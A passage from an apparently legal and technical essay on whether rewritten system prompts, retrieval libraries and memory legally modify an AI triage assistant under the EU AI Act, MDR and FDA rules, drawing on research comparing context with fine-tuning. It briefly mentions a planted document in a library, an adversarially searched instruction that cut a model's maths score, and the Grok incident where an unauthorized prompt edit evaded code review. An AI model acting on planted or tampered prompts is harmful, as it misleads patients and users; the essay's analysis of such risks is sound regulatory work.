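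The FDA deals more directly with updates to the model inside a device. The developer of a foundation model, a general model that other companies build products on, could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it in a "device master file". In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the developer to a gel capsule manufacturer that doesn't want to share its recipe with the drug companies it supplies, even though the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drugs.

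Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a developer's file wouldn't authorise its model for any medical use, and that the device's manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. If a developer replaces the model behind the triage assistant, the triage company therefore can't rely on the developer's file as proof that the assistant still works. Katten notes that monitoring after release may also have to cover the foundation model. That would help with a model update the triage company didn't choose, but it wouldn't detect a hospital's rewritten prompt unless the company also monitored the assistant's ratings.

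MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no precedent for how the FDA handles prompts or retrieval in the plan for a cleared generative device. The FDA intends to use the responses to the paper in future guidance. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 responses, with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

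### Significant changes in EU device law

Like the US rule, EU law starts from a change's possible effects, not the technique used to make it. Under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), once a notified body has approved a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its prescribed conditions of use.

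The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national authorities, has published more detailed guidance on software. MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, from 2023, contains examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a decision flowchart. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could draw on it when listing changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications under the AI Act. He adds that the Commission would have to allow for the particular features of AI and the much wider range of uses the Act covers.

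Another reason for caution is that the group wrote the document for Article 120 of the MDR, a transitional rule for devices with certificates under the EU's older directives. Such a device can stay on the market for a limited period, as long as its design and intended purpose don't change significantly. After a significant change, the manufacturer needs a certificate under the current rules. The threshold wasn't designed to show whether earlier test results still describe the device, which is what matters for re-assessment under the AI Act. It also doesn't apply to a triage assistant that a notified body first certified under the MDR.

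Joint guidance from the MDCG and the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises on the AI Act, treats the two laws as applying side by side (MDCG 2025-6, June 2025). The same change can therefore raise two questions with different answers. Suppose a new system prompt tells the triage assistant to stop giving reasons for its ratings. The assistant still recognises 95 of every 100 urgent patients, so the company might argue that its clinical performance hasn't changed. But nurses can no longer check the reasoning, which may affect compliance with the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. (A notified body might well object under the MDR too, if nurses relied on the reasons to catch mistakes.)

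The exemption for predetermined changes in Article 43(4) of the AI Act doesn't by itself remove the need for a notified body's approval under the MDR. The triage company could use one plan for both laws, but it would have to make sure the notified body had accepted the plan under both.

### What carries over to the AI Act

The contents of a PCCP would also work well under the AI Act. The Act requires a detailed description of predetermined changes but gives little guidance on how to organise it, and the FDA's three parts would provide a structure. A provider that had written the invented plan for new libraries could make a strong case that it foresaw a new edition. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether their software's output affects other equipment. Considering this would have been useful in Schnurr's hospital example, where one company recalibrates the risk scores that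 another company's alarm system depends on.

The legal protection is harder to carry over to the AI Act. In the United States, a manufacturer can make a significant change without a new submission only if the FDA has authorised its plan for that change. FDA staff can ask for revisions to the plan, and if they remain dissatisfied, they may refuse to authorise the device until the manufacturer withdraws it. A provider that assesses its own recruiting tool under the AI Act can write an equally detailed plan, but nobody else has to agree that its tests are adequate or its pass marks high enough. The EU comes closest to the US system with high-risk medical devices, because a notified body examines their documentation before release.

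Departing from a plan also has different consequences under US device law and the AI Act. A US manufacturer that makes a listed change without following the protocol will probably need a new submission and may face enforcement. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a provider that departs from its plan can no longer argue that it foresaw the change, but the change is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A harmless departure is therefore less likely to have legal consequences under the AI Act, though someone has to show that it is harmless.

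A provider also can't simply add changes to the plan later. The AI Act's definition refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, so a source of guidelines that the company adds to its plan two years after release wasn't foreseen in that assessment. Similarly, a revised plan in the US generally needs a new submission. But a provider that assesses its own system could carry out a new assessment whenever it wants a wider plan, without waiting for a regulator. That makes it easier to revise a plan, including just before a change that would otherwise have fallen outside it.

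The FDA's guidance is written for manufacturers, but much of the difficulty under the AI Act comes from customers. In the invented plan, company staff test and install every library. If hospitals chose their own libraries, they would need to know which sources the plan permits and what tests to run, because a hospital that exceeded those limits could become the assistant's legal provider. The company would have to state the limits in the instructions for use, and preferably also build them into the software so that hospital staff couldn't load an unapproved library by accident.

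Finally, a pass mark requires some way of knowing the right answer. Doctors can usually find out afterwards which patients needed urgent care, but an employer can't find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The provider of a recruiting tool therefore has no direct equivalent of the 1,600 urgent patients. It could measure whether the tool ranks identical CVs consistently, or whether a new prompt changes the proportion of women on the shortlist, but it would first have to decide how much change in those figures is acceptable.

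## Whether prompts, documents and memory are part of the system

Article 3(23) covers only "a change to an AI system", so whether a hospital can modify the triage assistant by rewriting its system prompt depends first on whether the prompt is part of the assistant. The same is true of its library and its memory.

### The model and the rest of the system

Under the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system (Recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*). The triage company has added several such components to its language model, including a screen for nurses, a system prompt, a searchable library and a memory.

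*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, published in March 2026, screened 896 academic papers and gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. It found that the boundary between models and systems was often ambiguous. For current neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and "the configuration connecting these and any additional components".

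Under these definitions, the model includes its weights and any fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches without altering the original ones. A library of documents is part of the system but not the model, provided the developer has integrated it into the product. The paper also lists memory stores among the components of AI agents. A nurse's message is part of neither the model nor the system, because it is data the system processes while running.

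In the paper's main discussion, a system prompt stored in the product's configuration can be a core component of the system, but the summary tables class it as input to the model and not as a component. The first answer is better, because input to the model can also be a component of the system. Everything a language model reads is input to the model, including passages from the library, which the paper counts as a component. But Article 3(1) refers to the input that the *system* receives. When a nurse sends a message, the company's software adds the system prompt inside the product, so the prompt is input to the model but not to the system.

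A defender of the input view could point out that the prompt came from outside, since a hospital manager typed it into a settings page, but every software update comes from outside too. This argument would be stronger if the assistant discarded the prompt after using it, as it eventually does with a nurse's message.

At least one court has had to distinguish a model from the system around it. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, the court attributed the fault to the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the material. The case shows that the distinction can have serious consequences for whoever builds the system, although a criminal case under Chinese law can't settle what Article 3(23) means.

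Under the paper's definitions, a hospital can change the system without changing the model, though the paper leaves open when a modification is substantial.

### What makes a changed system the same system

Philosophers have long argued about the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace one plank after another until none of the original wood remains. If a ship is simply its planks, this is a new ship. If what matters is the purpose it serves and how it is meant to work, it may be the same one. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, published in May 2026, Andrea Ferrario applies a version of the second answer to AI. On this account, a system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

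- its function, meaning what its designers built it to do;
- the requirements it must meet to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy, robustness and useful explanations; and
- the degree to which it meets them.

The paper argues that the AI Act already works much like this. The conformity assessment records the system's intended purpose and requirements, monitoring after release tracks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification legally makes it a new system.

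One of the paper's examples is also a triage system, which sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the patients no longer resemble those in the data used to develop the system. The provider retrains it every night for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, but clinicians no longer find the explanations helpful. Ferrario concludes that the system remains the same only if the provider had determined these changes in advance and the system still meets its requirements to the same overall degree.

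The paper doesn't classify prompts, retrieved documents or memory. But its reasoning isn't specific to retraining, because a prompt that made the explanations useless would break the same requirement. That supports the view that a change's effect determines whether it counts as a modification, with an exception for planned changes.

But deciding whether a system is still the same can't replace deciding what belongs to it. If the outbreak lowers the system's accuracy before anyone retrains it, the system may no longer be the same by the paper's criterion, because it no longer meets its requirements to the same degree. Yet nobody has changed it within the meaning of Article 3(23).

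To measure this degree, the paper proposes combining accuracy, safety and other qualities into one score with a few broad levels. Small fluctuations would leave the level unchanged, so providers wouldn't have to dispute every minor dip. A drop to a lower level would be a reason to consider a new assessment. However, a combined score can let one quality make up for another. The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply separately, so better explanations wouldn't excuse an assistant that no longer reached its declared accuracy.

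Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as one system, but finds no criterion in the Act for deciding this for stand-alone high-risk systems. Context makes the question harder. If the triage company sells its assistant to twelve hospitals, all twelve copies have the same weights, but after six months each may have its own prompt and memory. An authority that finds a fault at one hospital needs to know whether the other eleven share it. The paper's audit checklist includes version and configuration identifiers, which would at least show which hospitals use the same prompt.

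### The technical documentation and the Commission's draft

According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to describe the system in general, including its intended purpose, key components and development process. The documentation must also cover how the system works, how its performance is measured and what relevant changes occur over its lifecycle. A system prompt that determines which patients count as urgent is a key component in the ordinary sense, but the duty to describe components doesn't settle what counts as one, especially for text that appears only after release.

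The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat several AI systems in one product as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A company therefore can't escape the high-risk rules by dividing a recruiting tool into small modules. The same principle covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Bollard and colleagues add that genuinely separable components may still be separate systems.

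In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission adds that an AI system can be high-risk even if a company supplies it as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. By analogy, a library of guidelines wouldn't fall outside the triage assistant just because another company's server stores it. This is only an analogy, because the Commission's guidelines concern whether a system is high-risk, not what modifies it.

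The draft guidelines will also remain non-binding once final. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in its guide *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable.

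### Control, persistence and documentation

Neither the documentation rules nor the draft guidelines establish whether a particular piece of text belongs to the system. Three criteria could help:

- *Control.* Text belongs to the system if the provider or deployer chooses it for the system as a whole.
- *Persistence.* Text belongs to the system if it stays in place after a session and can affect later ones.
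- *Documentation.* Text belongs to the system if the provider's technical documentation lists it.

The table applies them to the five routes, with retrieval divided into three cases.

| Content | Control | Persistence | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Part of the system | Part of the system | Part, if the provider documents the configuration properly |
| A nurse's query | Input | Input | Input, because the provider documents types of message and not each one |
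| Conversation history | Input, because the nurse and the model produce it | Input | Input, though the rule for shortening it may be part |
| Library that the hospital runs | Part of the system | Part of the system | Part, if the provider documents the library |
| Library that a third party runs | Outside the system | Part of the system | Probably part, at least as a named source |
| Live web search | Pages are outside | Pages are outside, because the assistant fetches them afresh | The search function is part, but the pages are not |
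| Persistent memory | Unclear, because staff supply corrections and software turns them into notes | Part of the system | The store is part, but the provider can't list future notes |

All three criteria put a system prompt inside the system and a single query outside it. Change A, the pasted case history, is therefore not a change to the triage assistant, while Change B, the stricter prompt, is. This counts heavily against the full input view, though not against the narrower version, which covers only what users supply during a session. Conversation history normally belongs with the query. (If a department kept one conversation open for a month, however, the history would work much like a memory.)

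Change D, the growing memory, is harder to classify. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* counts an integrated library, including its data, as a component, and it would be odd to treat a memory store differently. Each note added to memory would then change the system, but very few would meet the other conditions for a substantial modification.

Persistence alone is too broad a test. A hospital keeps patient records for years, and the assistant may read them at every visit, yet a new blood test result is plainly input. The record describes one patient, whereas a correction about chest pain can affect how the assistant rates everyone. The test works better if it covers only text that applies to cases in general. It can also be too narrow, because if a head of department tells nurses to paste the same strict instruction into every new session, the assistant stores nothing, but the result may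 be the same as in Change B.

The criteria also give different results for a library that a publisher runs on its own servers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* supports using control, arguing that legal boundaries are useful only if they match real differences in who can manage risks. A triage company can hardly prevent an error in a library that it can't edit. But if control decided what belongs to the system, the company could shrink what legally counts as its product by outsourcing the library. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components and services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give. The Act therefore provides for some parts of a system to come from other companies.

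Clearview AI, a US company, once drew a similar distinction, according to the same paper on definitions. It described its facial recognition algorithm as neutral technology, separate from the database of facial data that the algorithm searched. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so they don't show whether the technical argument succeeded.

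Control is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for deciding what is part of the system. The appliedAI Institute describes a recruitment platform that combines a vendor's core product, third-party modules and a language model plug-in that the employer built. The institute separates the system's functional boundary, which follows the platform's overall purpose, from the boundary of each company's responsibility. BSA, a software industry group, objects that the Commission's draft guidelines split responsibility between the company that makes a change and an upstream provider that can't see or control it. That is a reasonable objection to holding the upstream provider responsible for the change, but it doesn't show that the changed part is outside the system.

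Live web search is easier to resolve if the search function is treated separately from the pages it finds. Turning search on changes the triage assistant, because the hospital has given it a new source. A newspaper that corrects an article doesn't modify the assistant, even if the correction later affects a rating. For Change E, the result depends on where the planted document is. Under the persistence criterion, it would be part of the system if it were in the hospital's library but not if it were on the open web. The security requirement in Article 15 applies in both cases, so the provider can't use the distinction to excuse a weakness.

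Documentation is good evidence of what the provider assessed, but a provider shouldn't be able to exclude a component from the system by not documenting it. The European Commission's draft takes a similar approach to intended purpose, where a statement that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or sales materials promote them. An authority could treat components the same way. If the triage company advertised "always up-to-date guidelines", it would struggle to argue that the library wasn't part of its product.

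### A ward alarm that nobody touched

In Schnurr's hospital, four AI systems from different vendors support patients before, during and after surgery. Each has its own conformity assessment, and the hospital's clinical information system passes outputs from one to another:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of major complications and of death within 30 days.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
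- System C monitors patients on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for those in the high-risk class.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's estimates.

Under its declared change plan, System A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Systems B and C may now receive risk ratings outside the range their vendors validated them for, and System D depends on System C.

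In a hypothetical case, System C raises an alarm at 22 breaths a minute for high-risk patients and at 26 for low-risk patients. System A rated an 80-year-old patient as high-risk before its update and rates her as low-risk after it. When her breathing reaches 24 breaths a minute, System C no longer raises an alarm.

Now take 100 patients who deteriorate on the ward, of whom the old System A rated 80 as high-risk. If System C detects 95 percent of deteriorating patients with the tighter threshold and 80 percent with the looser one, it detects:

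80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.80 = 92

After the update, System A moves 20 of the 80 into the low-risk class. If the detection rate for each threshold stays the same, System C detects:

60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.80 = 89

System C now misses 11 patients instead of 8, although System A has become more accurate and nobody has altered System C. Nurses may also get fewer false alarms, which is why the vendor chose looser thresholds for low-risk patients.

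A risk rating counts as input to System C under all three criteria, because another company's product supplies it, it concerns one patient, and System C's vendor can document the type of rating but not each value. The update is therefore not a change to System C. The European Commission's account of safety components offers some support for this. It gives an unforeseen input format as an example of an external cause of malfunction, so a product can fail because of what it receives without anyone having modified it.

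If the hospital replaced System A with a competitor's product, the answer could be different, because the hospital would be changing the configuration that connects System C to its source. This distinction is somewhat uncomfortable because a competitor's product might produce almost the same ratings as the old System A, while the recalibrated version produces very different ones.

An alternative is to treat all four systems as one, so that the update changes one of its parts. Schnurr observes that the risks of the combination can change even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification. But the Commission's rule on combined systems concerns classification, and Bollard and colleagues place it among the principles for Annex III, whereas Schnurr's example concerns medical devices. There is also no initial conformity assessment of the four systems together, so nobody can check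 whether the update was foreseen in one. The combined system would also need a provider. The hospital connected the systems but developed none of them, and Schnurr leaves open where to locate the modification and how to divide responsibility.

Treating the rating as input leaves a practical gap because, according to Schnurr, the Act barely addresses how companies should tell each other about modifications. System C's vendor has to monitor its product after release, but it may learn of the update only when alarms start to fail. The hospital is better placed to notice the fall from 92 to 89 in time, because it could run System C on past cases with the new risk ratings before installing the update. The vendor could then correct the fall by adjusting System C's thresholds. Unlike the update, that adjustment would be a change to System C, so the vendor would have to check whether it had foreseen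 the adjustment in its initial assessment.

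## How far context can change what a model does

If a system prompt is part of the triage assistant, a hospital that rewrites it changes the system. A defender of the input view can still make the factual argument that text only steers a model within limits set by its training, and so can't do what retraining does. For the effect view, it is enough that a change in context sometimes matches the effect of retraining. For the range view, how well a provider can predict the result also matters.

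### Context as a change of weights for one query

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the signal for the current piece of text with signals from the rest of the context, and a small neural network then processes the result. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that context has exactly the same effect on a block's output as a certain small change in that network's weights.

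Let W be the network's first matrix of weights and x the piece of text that the block is processing, which they call the query. A(x) is the attention layer's output for the query alone, and A(C, x) is its output when the context C is present. Someone could remove the context and get the same output by adding this matrix to W:

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ ÷ ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is its squared length, which must not be zero. To check the formula, we can multiply ΔW by A(x). A(x)ᵀA(x) equals the squared length, so the two cancel and leave W(A(C, x) − A(x)). Adding the original W A(x) gives W A(C, x), exactly what the network computes when the context is present.

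Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every signal unchanged, A(x) is (1, 0) and A(C, x) is (1, 1). The context has added (0, 1). With semicolons separating the rows of a matrix:

ΔW = [0 0; 1 0]

W + ΔW = [1 0; 1 1]

(W + ΔW) × (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The altered weights turn the signal without context into the signal with context. The formula gives the smallest matrix that does this. The matrix has a simple form, one column multiplied by one row, and other researchers have used deliberate edits of that form to change facts a model has learned.

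Dherin and colleagues tested the full version of the theorem on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple regression problems. The model's outputs with context differed from those with altered weights by only about a millionth. When they fine-tuned the same model on the examples they had given it as context, its error fell in a similar way and its weights changed in similar directions.

This supports the idea that context and retraining can be equivalent, but only for one query at a time. A second query might have the signal (0, 1), which the context also turns into (1, 1). The matrix above adds nothing to this signal, so the second query needs a different matrix, [0 1; 0 0]. The combined matrix [0 1; 1 0] works for both queries. But if the context leaves a third query's signal of (1, 1) unchanged, the combined matrix wrongly turns it into (2, 2), and no single matrix is right for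 all three queries.

The computer never calculates or stores ΔW when it runs the model. The stored weights are the same before and after the query, so the theorem doesn't show any lasting change. The theorem also holds for every context, and even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. A nurse's pasted case history in Change A has its own ΔW, just as the stricter prompt in Change B does. Anyone who used the theorem to argue that prompts legally modify a model would have to accept that ordinary queries also modify it.

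Dherin and colleagues also calculated a single fixed matrix that approximates the context's effect on many queries. In a one-block transformer, the approximation became more accurate on new queries as they increased the number of sample queries from 1 to 100. If the triage company installed such a matrix in its product, it would be changing the weights.

### A common unit for context and training

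The theorem does not show how large the effect of a context is. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) measures the effects of context and fine-tuning in the same unit, the number of bits each saves when someone uses the model's predictions to encode the right answers. Suppose the triage assistant gives the correct rating a probability of 1/8 without a guideline in its context and 1/2 with it. The guideline saves log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits. If the company fine-tunes the model on the guideline instead, it can measure the saving the same way.

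For both routes, Chlon and Huang prove that the average saving has three parts:

average saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The first part is the information about the answer in the context or the new weights. Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations. For example, the model can learn that every answer must be one of five urgency levels, even from a text that contains nothing about the patient. Decoding loss is what the model loses by using the stored information poorly. Therefore, neither the context nor the new weights always have an advantage.

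In their experiments, whether context or training worked better depended on the data. On two tables of data, a model that read 128 rows as context predicted better in every run than decision trees trained on the same rows. For air pressure on aircraft wing sections, a model trained on 128 designs predicted better in every run, but with only 32 designs the model that used context did better in two runs out of three. These experiments compared different kinds of model, not one language model adapted in two ways. The language tests mainly used GPT-2, a small, old model, which made less use of a text in its context than it did after fine-tuning on the same text.

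### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same task

More direct evidence comes from experiments that compare rewriting a language model's prompts with training the same model. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this for six tasks, each with its own system built on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one version, an automated procedure ran the system, had a language model analyse its mistakes and rewrote the prompts. In the other, they trained a small adapter for the model using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This training used 24,000 trial runs per task, while the prompt procedure used about 3,900 on average.

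| Task | Original system | After reinforcement learning | After rewriting the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
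| Other mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

New prompts raised the average score by 9.62 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 3.68. The results were similar when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter. These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompts can make only minor adjustments. However, reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics and might have improved further with more runs or a different method, so the results don't show that prompts are better in general.

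Prompts that the procedure had written for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from a different company, by 9 points. A company could therefore transfer a substantial change in behaviour between products by copying text, which it can't do with a trained adapter that fits only one model.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a model has to learn an unfamiliar pattern from examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages whose "sentences" were strings of symbols that followed a hidden grammar. Each model received sample strings, either as training data or in its context, and then had to distinguish new valid strings from strings with one error. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores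 1.

All the models scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for instance 512. With up to 32 strings in context, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. That isn't a fair comparison by itself, because 512 examples are far more than 32, but fine-tuning usually won with equal numbers too. The two routes did equally well on related languages with slightly different grammars. (The models had no training in following instructions, so the results may not apply directly to a commercial assistant.)

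Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings were easy or hard for the model when it learned from context and when it was fine-tuned. The two patterns were similar after a few examples but became less similar as the model learned more. So even if a prompted model and a fine-tuned model recognise the same number of urgent patients, they may miss different ones. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected learning from context more than fine-tuning, which is another reason to treat a test of one wording as weak evidence about another.

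Text can also affect more of a model's answers when it is in the context than when the model is trained on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts through fine-tuning and in its context. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as the director of an invented film. The model almost never identified a celebrity from the description after fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, but it almost always did when the same sentences were in its context.

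Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for comparisons between nonsense words, and neither method worked well when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact. Fine-tuning often matched or beat context when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model write out the implications of the facts and then trained on those too. The result still matters for Change C because a new guideline in the library may alter the assistant's answers to questions that the guideline's writers never phrased, so tests that repeat the guideline's wording could miss part of its effect.

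### Many examples, and how the software chooses them

Change D, in which 200 staff corrections build up in the assistant's memory, resembles many-shot in-context learning, where the context contains hundreds or thousands of worked examples. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) compares this with fine-tuning on open Llama models. In one test of sorting questions into types, a model that had the examples in a 90,000-token context classified 88 percent correctly. Fine-tuning gave 83 percent with the same amount of text and 89 percent with all the available data.

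The two routes can also add to each other. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) found that open models already fine-tuned to translate English into Efik, a Nigerian language, improved further when given examples in context, even though the examples came from the same collection used for fine-tuning. So if a provider retrains the triage model on past corrections, leaving those corrections in the memory may still change what the model does.

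The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. Fifty examples that search software had selected for their similarity to the sentence did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 selected examples did as well as 1,000 random ones. The triage company might therefore alter the assistant's ratings considerably by changing the software that selects notes from the memory, without adding or deleting any notes. More examples didn't always help, and the open models were particularly inconsistent with large numbers of them.

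### When the same information arrives in pieces

Context can change a model's performance even if nobody gives it new instructions or facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 conversations. The model either received the whole task at once or had it revealed over several messages by a simulated user.

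In one of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting might answer three hours. They found that models often attempted a full answer too early in this way, then relied on it too heavily when the missing information arrived.

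On average, performance was 39 percent lower when the information came in pieces. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so bad wording was not the cause. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100.

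A nurse who enters a patient's symptoms in five short messages might therefore get worse advice than one who enters them all together. If the triage company measured its 95 percent on complete notes, the figure may not hold for a department where staff type as they examine the patient. In that case, the company has failed to test a foreseeable way of using the assistant, but no one has modified it.

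Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their abilities but misunderstand what the user wants. They report a method that considerably reduces the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead retrained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in conversation as they would if they had all the information at once. The retrained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

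This success also shows that the effect of a given context depends on the weights. If the triage company switches to a model that copes better with conversation, a way of working that used to lower the assistant's accuracy may become harmless. The reverse can also happen, so test results for a prompt or a memory apply to the model the company tested.

### Shifts after debate and reading

Long contexts can also change a model's positions on contested questions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a period of interaction. They use "belief" to mean the position a model states, and don't claim to measure anything inside the model. They also recorded which action the model took when a task required it to choose a tool.

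In one set of experiments, models debated moral and safety questions with each other, or one model tried to persuade another, over up to ten rounds. In the other set, models read long political texts or researched a political subject themselves, without anyone trying to persuade them. The table shows the percentage shift in stated positions, then the shift in actions.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
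|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Grok 4 had the largest shift in stated positions after reading, 27.2 percent, though Geng and colleagues tested it only on reading and research. The questions were chosen partly because models disagree about them, so the figures probably overstate how much models would shift on questions with a settled answer. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs. A shift of 55 percent on moral dilemmas is not evidence that a triage assistant would change 55 percent of its ratings.

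A model's statements and actions didn't always change together. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions shifted more than its stated positions, while the reverse was true of GPT-5. In longer conversations, stated positions changed early and then settled, but actions kept changing. In the triage example, a hospital that asks its assistant how it defines an urgent patient, and gets the approved definition, therefore still has to check the ratings.

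It was also difficult to trace a shift to particular sentences. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each political question and had the models read the rest. When they hid 200 sentences, DeepSeek V3.1's shift after conservative texts fell from 16.7 to 6.7 percent, but its shift after progressive texts rose from 10.0 to 27.8 percent. They used only ten questions for this test, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, a hospital that searches a new library for the word "urgent" may not find every influential passage.

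### Instructions that don't hold

In one medical study, instructions in the context had too little effect on what the models did. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular language models that the FDA had not authorised as medical devices. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Across a range of scenarios, both models still readily gave the kind of advice for which a product needs authorisation as a device.

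A provider therefore can't rely on the system prompt alone to keep a product within its intended purpose. If the triage company tells its assistant to advise only on adults, it should test what happens when a nurse enters a child's symptoms. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the results also complicate the range view, because a range set only in the prompt may not match what the assistant does.

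A model may also follow a harmful instruction imperfectly, so the stricter prompt in Change B might do less damage than its wording suggests.

Chlon and Huang tested a simple way to measure how much a document affects a model's judgments. Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Mini, judged factual claims first with a passage of evidence and then without it. How much their judgments changed helped show whether the passage supported the claim. Given one claim with good support and one without, the method ranked them correctly about 91 percent of the time. The claims weren't medical, but the triage company could similarly remove one guideline at a time from its library and see which ratings change.

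Text can also make a model perform worse without being false or contradicting the task. Agrawal and colleagues used their procedure in reverse to search for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The instruction they found left the task description intact, but the model's score fell from 76 to 10 percent. In most failures, the model didn't fill in its final answer properly, so the score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. For a hospital, though, an assistant that works out the right rating but fails to display it is still inaccurate.

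### Changes to Grok's system prompt

A deployed product provides a less controlled example. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), this lasted a few hours, and one such conversation began with a question about a baseball player's statistics.

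xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had investigated and reversed the change. The company also said that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes", and it promised further checks.

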